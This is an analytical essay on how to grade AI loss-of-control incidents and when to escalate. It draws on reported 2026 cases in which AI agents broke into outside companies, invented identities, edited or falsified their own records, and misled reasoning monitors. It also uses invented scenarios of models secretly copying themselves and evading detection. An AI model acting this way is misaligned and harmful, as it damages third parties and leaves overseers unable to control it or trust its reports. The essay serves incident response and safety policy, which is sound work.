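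It is also unclear whose conduct an assessor should grade. METR estimates that a single agent issued about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others followed instructions, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that the group could learn from. A single score for the incident describes the most active agents better than it describes most of the 700 agents involved.

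The Loss of Control Observatory's evidence score doesn't suit a case with thousands of pages of logs, but its harm scale applies. The repairs needed specialised expertise, which scores a 3, and OpenAI brought in outside security experts, which may raise the score to 4. The AISI case would score close to 0.

The loss-of-control trigger in California's law does not apply because nobody was hurt. The deception trigger comes closer to applying. ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the test was designed to elicit false transcripts. It could argue that fooling a grader is different from subverting the company's controls, and that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. A regulator might quote in reply OpenAI's statement that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". New York's law was not yet in force.

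OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Level 2 on the institute's own criteria

The Institute for Security and Technology published its Level 2 rating on August 6. It chose that level because the behaviour had moved from test environments to production systems and because all the cases showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had an example of every indicator except that one.

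The institute also found goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, and deception and manipulation in the AISI case, which it considered the most concerning. It mentions scheming in its opening summary but not in any of its three assessments.

Level 2 looks too low by the institute's own criteria. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of incidents in real use, with two or more indicators present together. The institute found two indicators in one case and three in another. It also described a pattern in which agents focused on completing a hard task while some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet.

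The best argument for rating the incidents Level 2 is that they all happened during tests rather than ordinary use. The institute does not rely on this argument. It says the incidents "manifested in deployment, not just in testing", and if that is right, they differ little from Level 3 incidents.

Level 4 is harder to justify. The AISI case has three indicators, and the false identities and edited activity look like strategic concealment, but AISI found no harm. The Hugging Face case caused measurable harm, and METR's later finding about falsified transcripts arguably adds deception to the institute's two indicators, for a total of three. However, a handful of incidents at a few organisations is not widespread. Level 4 is also on the irreversible side of the institute's line, which seems a poor fit for an incident that OpenAI ended by stopping a test and rebuilding some servers.

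Evidence for a higher rating has accumulated since August 6, including detailed findings from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its August post, the institute asked whether it was a coincidence that all the cases came from two AI companies. Fischer and Presta have since described a case from a third company, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They also describe how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Verma returned to the summer's break-ins on December 3, but no revised rating is known.

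### Low by harm, high by conduct

Of the three sets of incidents, the Hugging Face incidents rank first by known harm, Anthropic's second and AISI's last. AISI's probably rank first by deception, because its agent invented people and then altered its own record when somebody challenged it. Anthropic's would rank last, because the company found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of them.

The rankings differ because harm depends on who and what an agent happens to encounter. AISI's agent failed because a maintainer was suspicious. A busier maintainer might have accepted the code, even with no difference in the agent's conduct up to that point. Mythos 5 broke into a security company by chance. It had no prior information about the company and got in only because the company's malware scanner installed the package.

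A model's behaviour also varies by chance. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from its internal research model, which stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. Researchers later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack on most attempts, so a grade based on the original run alone would have been too generous.

The Mythos 5 incident shows another weakness in grading deception. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. The model had not tried to hide anything, so it would get a low score for deception, but its reasoning misled the monitor much as a lie would have.

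The harm ranking is the right one for deciding how much help the victims need and whether a government should intervene immediately. None of these cases would have justified shutting down a cloud region. The conduct ranking is better for deciding what to do with the model. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and stopped training its derivatives. That was a sensible response because the model's agents had organised hundreds of other agents into an attack, though it would have been puzzling if the model had merely deviated.

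### A warning or a failed test

OpenAI's description of the break-in changed as it learned more. On July 21 it called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By August 26 it was calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last.

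Others regard the incidents mainly as failures of testing. The companies and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and then did not contain the models properly. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats Anthropic's cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four tests. Bhushan makes a similar point about the AISI case, where the agent's capability was broader than its intended authority.

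Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" anthropomorphizes agents and obscures the real issues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

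The testing failures explain how the agents reached outsiders, but not why they continued once they had reason to stop. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure", because Claude had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

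AISI similarly found that, in a number of runs, misconfigured instructions had led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope, but that in some runs it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly.

Better tests would still have helped, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic also stresses that its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and it does not regard the behaviour as a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on the model's restraint when the other safeguards are off.

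The break-in is just as serious for the company that ran the test if it is classed as a testing failure. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which may help the state's argument.

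## Whether incidents pass through the grades in order, and whether they can be graded in time

On Apollo Research's scale, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a deviation from beginning to end. Ordered grades, however, encourage people to expect that an incident will move up one grade at a time, giving responders a chance to act before it gets worse.

### Three claims about order

The expectation that incidents pass through the grades in order mixes up three claims. The first is that a single incident climbs from deviation to bounded to strict loss of control. The second is that small incidents in general come before large ones, even if no single incident climbs. The third and most modest is that the grades only sort outcomes, as the magnitude scale does for earthquakes. Some large earthquakes follow smaller ones, but seismologists can identify a tremor as a foreshock only after the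 larger earthquake has happened.

Apollo's degrees best support the modest claim. Stix and colleagues graded each scenario by its outcome, not by the events leading up to it, because most scenarios had several overlapping causes that they could not separate consistently. They thought it might be worth grading the event just before extinction instead of extinction itself, but left that to later research. They say one reason the boundaries between degrees are hard to draw is that one degree could cascade into another, but they don't estimate how often this would happen.

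Chin and colleagues argue that a partial loss of control can escalate into further loss, and that people can recover only if they have systems at every relevant level to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. For example, if a port's AI scheduler fails and the staff can still assign berths by hand, the incident ends at the port. If they can't, ships wait offshore, factories run out of parts and the loss spreads to people outside the port. On this account, whether an incident escalates to a higher grade depends as much on the surrounding institutions as on the AI system.

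The Institute for Security and Technology supports the claim that small incidents come before large ones. Its interview about the warning levels quotes Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and presents the levels as a way to track warning shots before the point of no return. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assume this idea rather than establish it, since their method raises the rating as they find more incidents and clearer patterns. Stix and colleagues still list as an open question which sequences of events lead to a loss of control.

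### A powder keg and a spark

Apollo also describes a sequence, but separately from the three degrees. It begins with a state of vulnerability, which Stix and colleagues expect competitive pressure to bring about. In that state, an AI system is capable enough to cause a loss of control and either has the access it would need or could get it unaided. They compare this to sitting on a powder keg. An AI system might also create the state itself, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to gain resources that nobody meant it to have.

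A catalyst then sets off the loss. It can be misalignment, in which the system pursues something its makers did not intend, or a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault in a system whose goals are fine. Stix and colleagues give the example of older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". That string had almost never appeared in the models' training.

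After the catalyst, the loss either materialises immediately or remains suspended. In a suspended loss, an AI system might be accumulating resources without having harmed anyone, or safeguards might be holding it back. People may not know that the loss is suspended, or why.

This sequence does not follow the order of the grades, because it leaves out deviation and the same catalyst could lead to either a bounded or a strict loss. A system that is quietly accumulating resources may already be in a suspended loss, although the harm so far would count as a deviation.

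Stix and colleagues define a suspended loss as one that will materialise in the future, but then advise society to keep loss in "perennial" suspension, which would mean it never materialises. The advice makes sense only if a suspended loss is one that *could* materialise. They also don't distinguish vulnerability to a bounded loss from vulnerability to a strict loss. An AI system needs much less access to steal $3 billion than to end humanity, so a society could be vulnerable to a bounded loss long before it was vulnerable to a strict one.

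### Whether a spark is bound to come

Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, most pathways eventually lead to a loss of control. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction while in use. Stix and colleagues therefore call every deployment in such a state "a roll of the dice" and advise people to assume that control will be lost.

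The conclusion follows largely from the definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a catalyst, such as a malfunction, is enough to cause a loss. Some malfunction is almost certain to occur, but it may not be one that could cause a loss. The "SolidGoldMagikarp" fault, for example, was a real malfunction that would have been harmless in nearly any setting. If the definition means that *any* malfunction would be enough, society may never reach such a state. If only certain malfunctions would be enough, society could reach it quite easily, but then the fact that systems malfunction does not show that a loss is coming.

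A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *n* be the number of malfunctions and *q* the chance that any one of them causes a loss of control. If the malfunctions are independent, the probability of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 100 malfunctions a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance that each causes a loss of control, the probability of a loss within ten years is 63%. With a one-in-a-million chance, it is 0.1%. If these chances stayed constant, the probability of a loss would approach certainty over unlimited time in both cases, but a government would plan very differently for them. If the chance instead started at one in a thousand and better safeguards halved it every year, the probability of a loss ever occurring would be about 18%.

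The model is too optimistic in some respects. Thousands of copies of an AI system can share the same flaw, so their malfunctions may not be independent. A misaligned system might also wait until the safeguards were weak, and the chance of a loss would then depend on its judgement rather than on luck. But Stix and colleagues do not estimate any of these probabilities, and the fact that most branches on a diagram lead to a loss of control does not show that one is likely. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for a loss of control, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

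Their stronger point is that the risk changes each time a developer updates a model or a customer gives it new permissions, so an earlier safety assessment may no longer apply. An organisation can check for such changes without waiting for an incident.

### A fast path and a slow path

Two invented cases show that the harm an AI causes need not match how much control people have lost over it. In the fast case, a highly capable model at an AI company copies itself to a rented server. The copies double in number every six hours for three days, each using about $10 of stolen computing time. They then spend two months secretly preparing a biological attack that kills everyone.

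In the slow case, a country lets an AI system balance its electricity grid. The system works well and obeys every instruction. Electricity becomes cheaper, and over the years the grid company gets rid of the people and equipment it would need to run the grid without AI.

| Time | What has happened | Harm so far | What regaining control would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast: first hour** | One unauthorised copy is running | $10 (Apollo score 7) | Switching off one server |
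| **Day 1** | There are 16 copies | $160 (score 15) | Help from a few cloud companies |
| **Day 3** | There are 4,096 copies in a dozen countries | About $41,000 (score 31) | An international shutdown, which might fail |
| **Month 2** | The attack is ready | Still about $41,000 | Probably impossible |
| **Month 3** | Everyone is dead | Score 100 | Impossible |
| **Slow: year 1** | Staff overrule the AI system 40 times a month | None | A few minutes |
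| **Year 5** | Staff overrule it once a year, and the last experienced operators retire | None | Several days, with some blackouts |
| **Year 9** | The company has dismantled the manual controls | None, and bills have fallen | Weeks without power across the country |
| **Year 12** | After an update, the system favours data centres over homes during a cold spell | First deaths | Weeks without power in winter |

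The fast case goes from deviation to strict loss and skips the bounded grade. The death toll would pass through the bounded range, perhaps within days, but the event would never be bounded because people could not have contained the attack at any point. A scale based on harm would rate the incident as minor for two months after the best opportunity to stop it.

In the slow case, regaining control becomes extremely costly between year 5 and year 9, but there is nothing to grade until year 12. An assessor using Apollo's formula in year 9 would find an economic gain. The deaths in year 12 are the first visible result of decisions the company made years earlier, but they might look like the start of the problem.

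Bollinger and colleagues use two similar fictional cases. In one, an AI agent spends several weeks obtaining extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. When researchers try to isolate it, copies are already running elsewhere. In the other, an AI system that manages military supplies drifts from its commanders' intentions for six months while giving explanations that satisfy its overseers. The commanders discover the problem only in combat, when units at the front run short of supplies.

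These cases are invented, so they show only what a harm-based scale could miss, not how likely that is to happen. In the fast case, the model also has to avoid detection for two months while thousands of copies use stolen computing time, which would give people many chances to notice.

### Acute and chronic loss

In medical terms, an acute loss of control happens quickly and a chronic one builds up. Bollinger and colleagues use "chronic" for forms that don't fit the older idea of a single threshold. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe a related distinction between decisive and accumulative loss in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A decisive loss is an open and rapid takeover. In an accumulative loss, threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers a collapse, so it can still end very suddenly.

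A loss of control can be acute or chronic regardless of whether it is active or passive, because speed and resistance can vary separately. The supermarket agents that bought several months' supply of rice caused an acute problem without resisting anyone. An AI system that spent five years quietly weakening its monitors would cause a chronic loss that was also active.

The difference matters for evidence as well as definitions. Uuk and colleagues reviewed only experiments on unintended active loss, in which an AI system seeks power. Those experiments might reveal a disposition to make secret copies, as in the fast case, but could not reveal anything about a grid company that no longer employs enough operators.

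Bollinger and colleagues found in several parts of their research that operators supervise agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Detecting this requires watching the operators, and none of the technical methods the researchers examined was built to do that.

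### Looking for failures in the control loop

Barrett and colleagues apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats safety as a problem of control and does not need harm as a starting point. A controller sends commands to a process, receives information about it through sensors, and uses a mental model of how the process works to decide what to do. For example, a driver watches the road, predicts how the car will respond, and presses the brake. An accident can happen even if the brakes work, because the driver might not see ice on the road.

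Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop and look for unsafe commands. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give a command at the wrong time, or keep it in force too long or not long enough. Finally, the analysts work out why each of these errors might happen.

Several failures from the summer of 2026 fit these categories. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were misusing the shared service but left the test running, so nobody gave the necessary command. In July, OpenAI resumed testing after a two-day stop, and the agents were back on the internet the next day, so the stop was too short. Anthropic believed that its test agents had no internet access, so its mental model of the process was wrong. In principle, an audit could have found each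 weakness before the agents reached anyone else's systems.

An analyst using this method would also identify the problem with the electricity grid. Barrett and colleagues include cases in which people know they should shut a system down but won't, because they have come to depend on it. They also describe people relaxing safeguards after a period without accidents, which may only have been luck. In year 5, the analyst could therefore report that the "switch it off" command no longer worked in practice, although the system had never misbehaved.

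This complicates the idea that small incidents precede large ones. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the method, observed that control systems often decay because organisations become complacent when nothing has gone wrong. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. If AI follows that pattern, a quiet period could also be a warning, and officials who only counted incidents would miss it. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal reviews of every significant change, and treat the absence of such checks as a warning sign.

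This resembles Apollo's powder keg, since in both, dangerous conditions come before the event that sets off the loss. STPA adds a practical procedure for finding those conditions. Leveson also warns investigators against focusing on the event that set off an accident, because another event would probably have exposed the same weaknesses later.

Barrett and colleagues analyze only a simple arrangement in which people directly control a system that contains AI. They leave out agents that interact with each other, as happened on OpenAI's message board, and say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI systems far more capable than today's. The method produces a list of weaknesses rather than a grade, so if two grid companies each had ten weaknesses, an official would still need to judge which company was closer to losing control.

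### What RAND found missing

Even responders who accept that harm is a late sign still need to notice an incident, decide that it is serious and stop it. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND examined preparations for an AI loss of control and found gaps in all three.

Experts disagreed about which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best. Detection depended on developers testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. If a model's weights are public, anyone can modify and run it with little or no monitoring.

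Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They considered standard computer security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential for containment but thought they might not be enough. Containment might fail altogether if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

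They recommended a shared definition and shared criteria for detection, escalation plans that developers practise regularly, protection for employees who report problems, and fast, flexible containment measures. California now has a reporting law that protects whistleblowers, and the scales published in 2026 propose grades that could serve as thresholds. But the grades mostly don't oblige anyone to act, and the summer's break-ins exposed the same gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

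Defining loss of control without relying on harm is hard, as RAND's own definition shows. It describes loss of control as a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Responders who took this literally could not confirm a loss of control until the consequences had begun.

### Cheap containment comes first, knowledge comes later

In the fast case, if the copies double every six hours, a two-day delay multiplies them by 256. Responders who wait for better evidence may well get it, but by then they will need an international operation instead of one phone call to a cloud company. Real growth would probably be less regular and would stop when the copies ran out of money or servers, but any system that spreads will create the same trade-off.

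Recoverability is also hard to judge early because it has several parts. Gomez and colleagues ask in turn whether people can contain the incident, restore control, and return the technical systems to their earlier state, and finally whether society can return to its earlier state. Responders may get a first answer about containment within hours, but restoring computers can take weeks, and nobody may know for years whether a society has recovered. Even the first answer about containment can be wrong, as OpenAI learned when agents returned after the July clean-up.

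Different people also hold different parts of the information. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a developer whose model weights are stolen will probably never see the resulting harm, while the victims may not know which model caused it. If a rule requires confirmed harm, the case will typically reach the authorities only after severe, irreversible damage has spread. They recommend working out in advance who could observe each stage of an incident, and placing triggers where someone has the necessary information.

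A scale can help only if someone is looking for incidents. Anthropic found one of its break-ins in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, when an accurate grade could still help with the investigation but came too late for the response.

### How Fukushima's grade rose

The nuclear industry has decades of experience with provisional grades. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level represents an event roughly ten times as severe as the one below. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator revised its rating twice in a month:

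| Date | Rating | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | 4 | Accident with local consequences |
| March 18 | 5, for each of three reactors | Accident with wider consequences |
| April 12 | 7, for the site as a whole | Major accident, the same level as Chernobyl |

The regulator took the last step because it had better information and had begun rating the reactors together, not because the accident had suddenly become 100 times worse. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, and releases had already fallen sharply when the grade rose. By April the regulator had estimated the total release at about 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent, while Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands.

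France's nuclear safety authority put the accident at Level 6 on March 15, three days before the Japanese regulator moved to Level 5. The delay was therefore partly a matter of judgement, not only of missing data.

Fortunately, the government acted without waiting for the grade. It declared a nuclear emergency on the evening of March 11, after the operator said it could not confirm that cooling water was reaching two of the reactors. By the following evening, when the official rating was still 4, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave.

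Nuclear authorities deliberately use one scale mainly to tell the public how serious an event is, and a separate set of emergency classes to guide the response. In the United States, plant operators assign those classes from conditions they can observe, such as a loss of power or cooling, without having to know how much radiation will escape. They must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing the signs.

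AI has no close equivalent to these emergency classes. If lawmakers attached duties to an outcome scale such as Apollo's, a low provisional grade could delay the response in a way that Fukushima's Level 4 did not. Judging AI incidents by their early signs would also lead to more mistakes, because engineers understand what happens to a reactor without cooling much better than anyone understands what an escaped AI system will do.

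Acting fast can harm people even when the danger is real. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among elderly evacuees. Any method of grading AI incidents early has to account for how the response will affect people.

### Three ways to grade early

Responders could grade an incident by its worst plausible outcome. If OpenAI's staff had done this on June 27, they would have asked what agents with unauthorised internet access might do, and would probably have stopped the test. A false alarm would have set their work back by only a few days, so the precaution would have been worth it.

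The method works less well when the response is itself harmful or disruptive. It effectively treats a possible disaster as certain, so very weak evidence could justify a shutdown that kills people. It may also give nearly every incident the same grade, since someone can usually imagine how a capable agent with internet access could cause a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with continuous harms that permanently satisfy a trigger, and conclude that "escalation becomes meaningless" if officials treat it as always on.

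Considering what an agent can access helps in judging how bad an incident could get. OpenAI's shopping agent could have done no more damage than the saved credit cards allowed, so its worst plausible outcome was still minor. But this limit is least reliable for the most capable systems, because they may be able to obtain more access.

Another option is to grade conduct first. Responders can often learn within hours that an agent copied itself or falsified a log, even if they don't know what it will do next. Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They leave intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it at the start and don't need it to escalate. The World Health Organization's rules likewise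 apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

Grading incidents by conduct produces many false alarms, because most misbehaviour leads to no harm. If companies found 20,000 unusual episodes a year and 1% involved an agent evading its monitors, they would have 200 cases to examine. If two people could check each case in two days, the work would need about four full-time staff. Companies could afford that, but they could not afford to shut down a widely used model 200 times a year. A conduct grade is therefore a good reason to pause an agent and preserve the evidence, but not to do much more.

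Automatic triggers, such as circuit breakers, act fastest. A company could suspend any agent that opened an unapproved network connection. If it ran 10 million sessions a day and the trigger was wrong once in every 100,000, it would wrongly stop 100 sessions a day, at a total cost of $5,000 if each stoppage cost $50. The same error rate would be intolerable for a trigger that disconnected a cloud region at a cost of $20 billion, which is why Gruetzemacher mostly reserves such measures for officials. A capable adversary might also learn the threshold and stay below it.

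These options suit different stages of one incident. A company could suspend an agent automatically, decide from the agent's conduct whether to keep it suspended, and consider the worst plausible outcome before asking others to take more disruptive measures. Grading the outcome could wait until someone had measured it.

None of this would catch the slow loss of the electricity grid, where the AI system misbehaves only at the end. A better trigger would measure dependence on the AI system. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. A grid company could similarly set a limit of four hours for switching to manual control and test it in a yearly drill. If staff missed the limit, the company would have to retrain them before giving the AI system more responsibility. A false alarm would mean some overtime and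 unnecessary training.

Whichever method responders use, they should publish the evidence behind an early grade and the date of the next review. They should also be able to raise the grade without admitting a mistake. A company that fears punishment for a high grade will tend to start low and wait for proof, and in a fast-moving incident that delay could last until containment is no longer easy.
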